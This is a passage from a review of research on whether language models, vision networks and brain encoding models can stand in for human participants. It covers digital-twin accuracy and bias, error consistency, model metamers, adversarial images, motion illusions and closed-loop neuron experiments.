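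Models often give correct answers that the people they are imitating would not know. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly. In one of Zhang and Ma's tests, people estimated the number of countries in Africa after seeing a high or low number, which usually pulls estimates towards it. Twins using Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. About 45% of people typically refuse in a vaccine scenario, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five models.

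Leakage of published results into a model's training data can hide its failure to reproduce human biases. People tend to stay with the default option, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in an unpublished one. A researcher who checked the twins only against classic experiments would have overestimated how well they reproduce human biases.

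The term "hyper-rational" fits the economic games less well. When participants could contribute to a common pot, people put in 74% of their money and Park and colleagues' best twins put in 56%. Contributing less earns a player more in this game. But the twins also sent less in a second game, where the amount sent was tripled and the partner could return some of it. People sent 68% of their money and the twins sent 52%. Partners returned 47% of what they received, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41 on average, and sending everything would have been the most profitable choice. Without any personal information, the model gave 50% in both games, so the twins may have stayed near this default rather than worked out which choice would earn the most.

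### Whose twins are less accurate

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suggest that such people may be better represented in the model's training data.

Richer information reduced most of these differences in Park and colleagues' study. The table gives the gap, in percentage points of accuracy, between the best- and worst-predicted groups:

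| Groups compared by | Twins with demographics | Twins with interview and survey answers | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political views | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The last column suggests a cause besides training data. The people whom the twins predicted worst, including those with very low incomes or without a high school diploma, also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so no method could predict their answers as reliably as other people's. The figures for education are uncertain because only 2.3% of the sample had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%.

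Political moderates were among the best predicted in Peng and colleagues' study and the worst predicted by Park and colleagues' interview twins. Different scoring may explain this. Peng and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, which favours people who answer near the middle of a scale, while Park and colleagues count only exact matches on most survey questions.

### Why the two teams disagree

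Park and colleagues conclude that interviews and surveys make simulations of particular people substantially better. Peng and colleagues conclude that digital twins create an illusion of personalisation and are not ready for use. A newer model explains little of the difference, because twins based on interviews and survey answers outperformed those based on demographics by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5. The interviews can't be the main reason either, since twins based only on survey answers did equally well.

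A more likely explanation is that the records differed in how closely they related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey from their other answers to that survey, or from an interview about work, family, religion and politics, which the survey also covers. Peng and colleagues used personality scales and reasoning problems to predict, for example, whether someone would share a particular news article. Zhang and Ma's results support this explanation, because the few earlier answers most relevant to personality predicted it nearly as well as the full record did.

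To test how much information the record contained, Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, to predict each new outcome from the same 500 answers. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when the training data included 650 people's answers to the new question. The twins had no human answers to the new question, yet they matched the correlation XGBoost achieved with about 180 people. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), emphasized this success more. It reported the same average accuracy and correlation, so the published version's harsher verdict reflects a change of emphasis rather than worse results.

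Park and two of his co-authors on the Stanford study now have a financial interest in the technology because they founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. The researchers do not claim that twins can replace people, and they advise anyone who needs accurate effect sizes or subgroup results to check these directly.

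Collecting a twin's record also costs money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, while the model's answers to 244 questions cost about $2 per person. The expense makes sense if researchers can reuse the record for many later questions, but those questions need to be close to what the participants have already talked about. The researchers give the example of an interview about fashion, which would be little help in predicting how someone exercises.

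## Vision models as predictors of human perception

Accuracy can be as misleading for vision models as it is for digital twins. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could label most photographs correctly, and so agree with people, by recognising the camera instead of the animal. But it would mistake a lion photographed with a phone for a pet.

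### Error consistency

A person and a network that each get 80 of 100 pictures right might miss the same 20 pictures or a completely different 20. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure that tells these cases apart, called error consistency. The person and the network agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. The measure compares this agreement with the amount expected by chance:

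κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a person each classify 80% of pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22. Most of the 75% agreement arises because both are usually right. κ would be 1 if they got exactly the same pictures wrong, and −0.25 if they never got the same picture wrong.

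The measure, κ, ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so it counts a person who mistakes a cat for a dog as agreeing with a network that mistakes it for a truck. Unequal accuracy also limits the score. When Geirhos and colleagues showed silhouettes of objects to people and networks, people got 75% right on average and networks 54%. Two observers with those scores can agree on at most 79% of pictures, so κ cannot exceed about 0.56.

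Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. κ on these pictures averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had the top score on the Brain-Score benchmark at the time, yet its κ with people was 0.066. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, reached 0.080.

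The networks agreed with one another far more than with people. Agreement between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was κ = 0.711, despite their different designs. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes but less human-like mistakes on ordinary photographs. On line drawings and the mixed pictures, their mistakes were not more human-like.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that machines now surpass people at recognising images with some kinds of noise, but still make systematically different mistakes. Linsley and Serre (2023) argue in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. The adversarially trained network that Talbot and colleagues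 used in 2024 did predict which photographs people would misread, so a network can make human-like mistakes, but a researcher can't tell from its accuracy whether it does.

### Images on which models disagree

Most photographs are of little use for choosing between two accurate models, because both label them correctly. Golan and colleagues therefore generated images to which two models assign incompatible labels with high confidence, so at least one model must fail to predict a person's answer.

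To make an image that model A labels as a 7 and model B as a 3, they started with random noise and scored it by the smallest of four numbers:

min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

Here A(7) is the probability model A gives that the image contains a 7, and so on. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score. If A ends up giving 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.2 to a 7, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

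They did this for every pair of nine models that classify handwritten digits, and showed 30 people 720 of the images along with 100 ordinary digits. For each image, people rated how likely it was to contain each digit. A second experiment, with 60 people, tested seven models that classify small colour photographs.

When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one network classified them with high confidence as, say, a 7 and the other as a 3. The model that best predicted people's ratings of digits instead learned what images of each digit look like and chose the digit that best accounted for a given image. In the second experiment, the best model combined this approach with ordinary classification, and adversarially trained networks were next best.

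No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, which Golan and colleagues estimated from how well the other participants' average ratings predicted each person's. The models' ranking also depended on the images. Ordinary classifiers predicted ratings of normal digits better than the best overall model did. Researchers might therefore reasonably choose one model to predict responses to normal photographs and another for strange or distorted images.

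### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different things that look identical to an observer. For instance, a screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that people can't distinguish from pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images that are metamers for a network and tested whether people could recognise them.

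A network processes an image in stages, each of which turns the previous stage's output into a new list of numbers. Feather and colleagues recorded the list *f*(*x*) that a photograph *x* produced at one stage. They then started with random noise *x′* and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖

while keeping the network itself fixed. Once the two lists are nearly identical, all later stages will also respond in nearly the same way, because they receive the same input. The network will therefore give the new image the same label as the photograph. Anything that still differs between the two images is something the network ignores by that stage.

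If people ignored the same things as the network, they would recognise the new image too. Participants chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise images matched at the network's early stages, but their accuracy was close to guessing for images matched at the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, including those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well models predict brain responses. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

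Feather and colleagues found that training without labels did not solve the problem, nor did training networks to rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Adversarial training made the metamers considerably easier for people to recognise, while adding random noise during training did not help. Even after adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late stages much less reliably than natural images. Among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

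Other networks often failed to recognise the same images, and their failures predicted people's failures. Each network therefore ignores some differences between images that affect both people and other networks. Before treating two images as equivalent because one network responds to them identically, researchers can easily test the images on several others. Agreement among networks is still weak evidence about people, because Geirhos and colleagues found that networks share many mistakes that people don't make.

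### Image changes that alter what people report

Networks also respond to image changes that people barely notice. The kind of pixel change used in adversarial training can make an ordinary network label an elephant as a clock, although people still see an elephant with a little noise. Many researchers took such adversarial images as evidence that networks and people see differently.

Early experiments with people gave conflicting results. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict how a machine would label many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that participants were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for this and for the choice of images,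 agreement fell almost to chance.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much stronger effects by using an adversarially trained network to design the changes. Each of their images consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and they measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these numbers. They allowed changes of up to 30, whereas two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image would shift each number by 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.08, which is small but visible.

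Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes to the pictures designed on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers. When the changes were designed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the change was meant to produce a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not have this effect.

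This is better evidence than a correlation on existing photographs, because the network predicted the effect of changing the image. But it overestimated the size of that effect. People typically needed a change about twice as large as the network did for their answers to shift by the same amount.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested far smaller changes, the smallest of which shifted no pixel by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels. An algorithm altered one copy of a picture, such as an omelette, to make networks favour "cat" and another copy to make them favour "truck". Participants viewed both copies for as long as they liked and chose which looked more like a cat. They had no obvious basis for choosing, but in tests of this kind with the smallest changes, they made the choice the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

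A researcher needs about 4,900 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of two percentage points, so casual observation would never reveal it. In half of the trials, Veerabadran and colleagues asked about the other target, for instance which omelette looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the clearer picture. Larger changes to the pictures increased the bias, but even the largest rarely made people misidentify a picture shown on its own.

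A network that wasn't used to design the images made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. Networks therefore predicted the direction of the effect on people but greatly overestimated its size, as language models often do with treatment effects. Networks of two quite different designs produced changes that influenced people, so the effect doesn't require a network to be wired like the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

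### Illusions in networks

An illusion is a hard test for a vision model, because the model has to reproduce a human error that its training would not obviously produce. The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that most people see turning. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) reported in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* that a network called PredNet reproduced the illusion.

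PredNet learns to predict the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and learns from its errors. Watanabe and colleagues trained it on hours of video from cap-mounted cameras worn by visitors to Disney World. They then gave it a still picture of rings that people see turning, repeated 20 times in a row, and measured any movement between the frames it predicted next. The predicted rings turned in the direction people see. The rings hardly moved in predictions from a control picture, which had the colours in a different order and in which people see no motion.

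Watanabe and colleagues concluded that predictive coding might help explain the illusion. Building on this result, *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) reported that a predictive network could create new illusions that work on people.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, confirmed the original finding with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten more copies on the same video, changing only the random starting values. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, and one predicted it in the opposite direction. The other five predicted weak motion or no motion resembling rotation. A researcher who trained only one network could have got any of these results by chance.

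People vary too. In a 1979 study of a related illusion, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the less common direction or saw it alternate. However, people still see the rings turn in a greyscale version of the picture, while neither the original PredNet nor any of the ten copies predicted rotation there. Ten more networks, trained on greyscale video, also failed to predict it.

Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020) gave a simpler explanation of the illusion in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*. They showed that an array of standard motion detectors predicts the illusion if the detectors' output levels off when the signal is strong. Their model needs no training on video and no predictive coding. It also accounts for the weak motion in the opposite direction that people see with certain shades of grey.

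Results from more recent networks have not settled the question in PredNet's favour. In *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that estimate movement in video, and simulated the small eye movements that may trigger the illusion. None produced the continuous rotation people see. One model, whose design draws on the brain's motion pathway, produced partial rotation in the right direction for the greyscale picture but in the wrong direction for a blue and yellow one.

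Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, used a different illusion, in which a striped patch moves along one path while its stripes drift sideways. People who see the patch out of the corner of their eye perceive its path as slanted. Maechler and Soni compared how video networks represented this patch with how they represented ordinary patches that followed either the real path or the perceived one. At every stage, the networks' responses fitted the real path better. Blurring the video to imitate peripheral vision made no difference.

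These studies suggest that one famous picture is a poor test of whether a network can stand in for human viewers. Testing several retrained copies of the network on a few variants of the picture, for which human responses are known, gives a much better idea of whether the match between network and viewers will hold.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Most claims that networks are the best models of human vision rest on scores from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which use a fixed collection of images. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that such scores can't show why a prediction succeeds. In ordinary photographs, many features occur together. Birds have a characteristic shape, but they also have feathers and often appear against the sky, so a network that relies on feathers will mostly agree with a person who relies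 on shape.

A controlled experiment separates the features by changing one and keeping the others fixed. For example, a picture with a bird's outline and a fish's scales can show whether the outline or the scales determine the answer. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, and Bowers and colleagues argue that modellers should try to explain those results rather than compete for the best predictions. The results from Geirhos and Feather support part of their case, since networks with leading benchmark scores failed both tests.

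*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with replies from other researchers. Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that the critics had offered no better model and had avoided the public benchmarks for comparing models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that can cover many abilities, whereas traditional models in psychology often explain a single phenomenon.

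Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accepted much of the criticism. They listed ways that networks fail to match people, including in how they judge the similarity of objects, use an object's overall shape, and group parts into wholes. But they pointed out that such failures are often temporary. Networks used to rely on texture far more than people do, but by 2023 some relied on shape about as much as people do. Linsley and Serre likewise thought better training data and learning methods could fix the problem.

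In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues denied wanting researchers to abandon networks. They objected to emphasising successful predictions and playing down failures. They also rejected the idea that a serious model of vision must accept any image as input, a requirement that excludes many of psychology's older theories.

Which of the two kinds of test is needed depends on how the network will stand in for viewers. If a designer wants to know which of many ordinary product photographs people will recognise fastest, a good score on a random sample of such photographs is relevant evidence, even if nobody knows what the network relies on. If she plans to remove colour from the photographs or simplify their outlines, that score may no longer apply, and she needs evidence from experiments that made similar changes. Passing both tests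 does not settle whether the network also explains human vision.

### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also train networks directly on human judgements to try to bring them closer to human perception. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They began with a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a car, nearly everyone picks the car. These choices show which things people consider alike, both across broad categories such as animals and vehicles and within them. Existing networks matched human judgements much better at some of these levels than at others.

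A large public collection of such choices already existed, but it covered too few pictures to retrain a large network safely. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained one model, the teacher, to imitate people's choices and used it to judge a far larger set of pictures. They then fine-tuned several other vision networks on the teacher's judgements. The fine-tuned networks agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of human judgements covering several levels of detail. They were also more often uncertain where people were. On standard computer-vision tests, they learned better from few examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image.

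The teacher is a stand-in for human judges, so the networks that learn from it may inherit its mistakes. The result is convincing because the networks were compared with fresh human judgements. But choosing the odd one out depends largely on what people know about objects. A network can learn that cats resemble dogs more than cars and still be insensitive to visual details that people notice, so improvement on this task doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers or human-like illusions.

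### Models that combine images and language

Language models that accept images are the easiest vision models to use in place of participants, because researchers can ask them in words what they see. They are also prone to leakage, because textbooks and websites describe famous illusions along with what people report. A model that says two lines with arrowheads at their ends only look different in length may be repeating what it has read about the illusion.

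In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), Tomer Ullman tested vision models on pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain none, such as a picture of lines that really do differ in length. The models he tested often described an illusion anyway, so their answers to the original illusions were poor evidence that they perceived anything as people do.

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared several of these models with people on tasks that require more than naming objects, such as judging whether a tower of blocks will stay up. Some models interpreted the pictures well, but they reasoned less well than people about physics, causes and other people's preferences. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. That could make them worse stand-ins on some tasks, though, because a model that correctly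 measures the lines in an optical illusion will not report the illusion that people see.

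## Experiments on brain models, checked in real brains

A person's report of what they see comes at the end of a long process in the brain. Encoding models predict how particular neurons or brain regions respond earlier in that process. Laboratories can often measure the same neurons again, so researchers can use a model to choose or design a stimulus, present it to a living brain, and check whether the predicted response occurs.

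### From an image to a predicted response

The encoding model for sentences described earlier predicts one number for a whole network of brain regions. A model of single neurons works in much the same way, but it also has to capture which part of an image each neuron responds to. In a typical example, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 29,608 neurons in six mice viewing tens of thousands of natural images. The neurons were in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex.

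In the team's model, four layers of a network turn an image into a stack of feature maps. Each map gives the strength of one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, at every position in the image. A separate readout for each neuron then combines the maps into a predicted response:

*ŷ* = Σ *w*(*c*) · *u*(*x*) · *v*(*y*) · *f*(*c*, *x*, *y*)

Here *f*(*c*, *x*, *y*) is the strength of feature *c* at position (*x*, *y*), and the sum runs over all features and positions. The weights *u* and *v* pick out the neuron's part of the image, while *w* sets how much each feature matters. Splitting the weights this way keeps their number small. With 16 features on a 20 by 20 grid, this readout needs only 56 weights per neuron, instead of the 6,400 needed to give every combination its own weight.

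The team tested the model on 500 images that each mouse saw ten times, and used the repeats to estimate the noise in each neuron's responses. The score removes that noise from both the model's error and the total:

1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

If a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, and the model's mean squared error is 7, the model explains 30% of the total variance but 75% of the variance that depends on the image. The team scored only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to the repeated images, so the results don't cover the other half.

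### Designing a stimulus for a neuron

With a fitted model, a researcher can search for the image that should excite a neuron most. Software can calculate how much the predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent starts from random noise and repeatedly changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the prediction:

*x* ← *x* + η · ∂*ŷ*/∂*x*

where η sets the size of each step. The software also holds the image's overall contrast fixed, because otherwise it could often raise the prediction just by making the image more intense.

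For example, suppose a neuron responds to only two pixels, and its predicted response is 3*x*₁ − *x*₂, where each *x* is a pixel's brightness relative to grey. The contrast is fixed so that *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1. The gradient is always (3, −1), so the search ends with the first pixel bright (0.95) and the second fairly dark (−0.32), for a predicted response of 3.16. In a real encoding model, the gradient changes with the image, so the search takes many steps and can end at different images depending on where it starts.

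Gradient ascent can also end at a strange pattern because the model greatly overestimates the neuron's response to it. Only a recording from the real neuron can then expose the error.

### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, researchers use a model to choose stimuli, present them to a living subject, and compare the response with the model's prediction. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published an influential test of this kind in 2019. They used a network to generate images meant to push neurons in monkeys' visual cortex towards chosen levels of activity, and the images did change the neurons' activity. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* reports the team's view that this ability to change neural activity makes such models useful whether or not anyone understands how they work.

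Edgar Walker and colleagues ran a similar test in mice the same year and called the procedure an inception loop. They recorded neurons in V1, fitted a model to the recordings, and generated the image that should excite each neuron most. They then showed the same mice these images and control images, and the neurons responded more strongly to the generated ones.

Tuckute and colleagues extended the method to people and to language. Three new volunteers read the 500 sentences selected with the model, mixed at random with the 1,000 used to build it. Compared with those 1,000, the average response of the brain's language network was 85.7% higher for sentences the model predicted would evoke strong responses and 97.5% lower for those it predicted would evoke weak ones.

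These percentages depended on how the sentences were presented. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences shrank to 12.9% and 56.6%. Both times, the effects went in the predicted direction, but no single figure describes their size.

Predictions for single sentences were much less certain. Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43, against a noise ceiling of 0.62. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the correlation was 0.30, against a ceiling of 0.39. If the responses are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.30 means the model would correctly pick which of two ordinary sentences got the stronger response about 60% of the time. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect model would be right only about 63% of the time.

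Tuckute and colleagues also tried designing sentences instead of searching for existing ones. They used gradients to alter random sentences, then had two people read them. The sentences altered to raise brain activity raised it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not. The most likely reason for this failure is that many of the altered sentences resembled lists of unconnected words, which the model had never been fitted to.

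The search through existing text turned up sentences that few experimenters would have thought to write. Thousands of people rated them for properties such as grammar and plausibility. The language network responded most to sentences in the middle of both scales, such as "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." It responded less to strings that barely resembled language and to sentences that were easy to understand. Ordinary stories contain few mid-scale sentences, so an experiment that used only stories could easily have missed the pattern.

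### Stimuli unlike the training data

Vision scientists have long relied on simple artificial stimuli, such as drifting stripes and moving dots, because these let them vary one property at a time. Models trained on natural videos have tended to predict responses to these stimuli poorly. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, improved these predictions by pooling recordings from many animals.

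Wang and colleagues trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. Part of the network, called the core, turns video into features useful for predicting neurons' responses in all the mice. The other parts account for what differs between animals, including the direction of their gaze, their running speed and the tuning of each neuron. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts, using between 4 and 76 minutes of responses to natural video.

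Each model's score was its correlation with the recorded responses divided by the noise ceiling. On new natural videos, models with the shared core passed 0.65 in all four new mice with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for five kinds of stimulus absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, while models without it needed more than an hour.

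A more demanding test compares the model's result with that of a classic experiment on the same neuron. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Wang and colleagues measured this preferred angle for about 30,000 neurons in three mice, then repeated the measurement on the model. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective in the model, the two angles differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cut-off, which included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees.

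The cut-offs use the model's estimate of how selective each neuron is, so a researcher can tell without another recording which predictions are most likely to be accurate. The figures exclude the remaining 57% of neurons, many of which may have no clear preference to predict.

### Classic human experiments rerun on a model

In people, encoding models mostly predict functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts activity across the whole brain. Within it, existing AI models turn video, sound and text into features. Another network, trained on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people, combines these features to predict activity at some 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex and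 8,800 deeper in the brain.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on 695 people from four other studies. In the study with the clearest scans, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for the median participant's own scan. This does not mean that the model predicted any individual so well. A single scan contains a lot of noise, and averaging across a group removes much of it.

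They then reran experiments from Individual Brain Charting, a project that scans volunteers during a large set of classic tasks. The model's training data did not include the project's scans. For the picture experiments, they gave the model one image every eight seconds and took the predicted response five seconds after each image appeared, when the blood-oxygen signal peaks. Subtracting the average response to the other categories gave a map of the areas that respond more to faces, for instance, than to other things. The main results matched decades of research:

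| Comparison | Where the model predicted a stronger response |
|---|---|
| Faces with other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places with other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies with other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters with other pictures | Visual word-form area |
| Speech with other sounds | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, Broca's area |
| Sentences about emotional pain with sentences about physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
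| Sentences with lists of words | Temporo-parietal junction, mostly in the left hemisphere |
| Complex with simple sentences | Broca's area, mostly in the left hemisphere |

D'Ascoli and colleagues compared the predicted maps with the volunteers' average maps across 360 areas of the cortex. For the pictures, they report a significant correlation, but even a weak correlation of just over 0.1 would be significant if the areas were independent. Better evidence is that the predicted responses were strongest in the regions already known to respond to each category.

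Some of the reruns also differed from the original experiments. The model received English translations of the original French sentences, read by a speech synthesiser. The original film for one comparison of speech with other sounds was unavailable, so the researchers used clips from a collection that had supplied some of the model's training data.

All of these comparisons have well-known results. Using TRIBE v2 to rerun brain-imaging experiments that found no difference would show whether it produces false positives, as language models did in Cui and colleagues' study.

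The model is also a poor stand-in for the brain in experiments on early visual areas. These areas are laid out as a map of the visual field, but the model averages the video features over the whole picture to save memory, which discards information about where things appeared.

### Experiments that stop at the model

Some researchers now use models to run experiments that no laboratory has yet tried on an animal. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model of V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. One earlier study had found that some V4 neurons respond more to outlines and others to textures. Another had found that some respond more to solid-looking objects and others to flat ones. The two studies examined different neurons, so nobody knew how these response patterns were related.

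Bian and colleagues presented both kinds of stimulus to the same model, including about 30,000 images of solid objects, far more than a monkey could view in a recording session. Sites in the model that preferred outlines also tended to prefer solid objects, while those that preferred textures tended to prefer flat surfaces. This prediction is useful because a laboratory could test it with stimuli from the earlier studies, using the model to choose where on the cortex to record.

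In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe what monkey neurons respond to. For each neuron, an encoding model ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then compared captions of the top 15 and bottom 15 and wrote a short description of what seemed to excite or suppress the neuron. An image generator made new pictures from the description, and the encoding model predicted the neuron's response to them.

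For 96.1% of the 205 V4 neurons, pictures of what should excite the neuron had higher predicted responses than 95% of natural images. Random photographs reached that level for only about 10% of neurons. Pictures of what should suppress the neuron had predicted responses below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of neurons in V4, but for only 56% in V1, where the relevant features may be harder to put into words.

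However, the same encoding model selected the photographs and scored the new pictures. If it wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to red curves, the top photographs will contain red curves, the description will mention them, and the new pictures will pass the test. The high percentages therefore show that short descriptions capture the encoding model's behaviour. Showing the pictures to monkeys would test whether the descriptions also capture the neurons' behaviour.

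### Equally accurate models that differ inside

Different encoding models often predict the same brain's responses about equally well. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition to predict people's brain responses to films, but the average correlations of the top five teams, out of 263, ranged only from 0.206 to 0.215. Such small differences give researchers little reason to prefer one model's internal workings to another's.

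In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of eight models of mouse V1. They trained all eight on the same recordings from three freely moving mice and varied only the part of the network that processes each video frame. Then they froze the models and tested how easily a linear classifier could extract visual information from their features.

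Two of the models predicted neurons' responses almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The classifier also detected a faint target equally well with either model's features. But when it had to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had, its accuracy was 77.6% with the first model's features and 61.4% with the second's, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Two models can make the same prediction from different features. If one model has features *a* and *b* and predicts a response of 2*a* + *b*, another could have features *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *a* and predict *p* + *q*. The two predictions are equal for every image, but a researcher who examined the features one at a time would describe the models differently. A linear classifier would do equally well with either pair of features, because each pair can be calculated from the other by addition and subtraction.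 The models that Lima and colleagues compared must differ in some other way, since a linear classifier could extract the angle more easily from one than from the other.

When a model predicts how V1 neurons will respond to a new pattern, a laboratory can check the prediction by recording from those neurons. An explanation of how V1 produces that response may be true only of the model if it is based on the features inside a single one. Researchers can repeat the analysis on several equally accurate models and drop any conclusion that doesn't hold in all of them. But models trained on the same data in similar ways may share features that the mouse brain lacks.

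A model's predictive accuracy still gives some information about its internal activity. Across the eight models, those that predicted better tended to support more accurate detection of faint targets and identification of angles. Their internal activity was also spread over more independent dimensions, as it is in V1, although it was generally still more concentrated than in real mice. Eight models from one family are too few to show whether other designs follow the same trend.

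### Where direct checks are possible

A laboratory that has fitted a model to a monkey's neurons can usually test the model's predictions on the same monkey. It can present the exact image that the model selected and repeat it to measure the noise. It can also choose the most extreme predictions, where a bad model is most likely to fail. Survey researchers can compare simulated answers with real ones too, but simulation is most attractive when they can't, because the people are hard to reach or the event has not happened yet. Repetition is also a poorer way to measure noise in surveys, because people who answer the same question ten times will soon start repeating themselves from memory.

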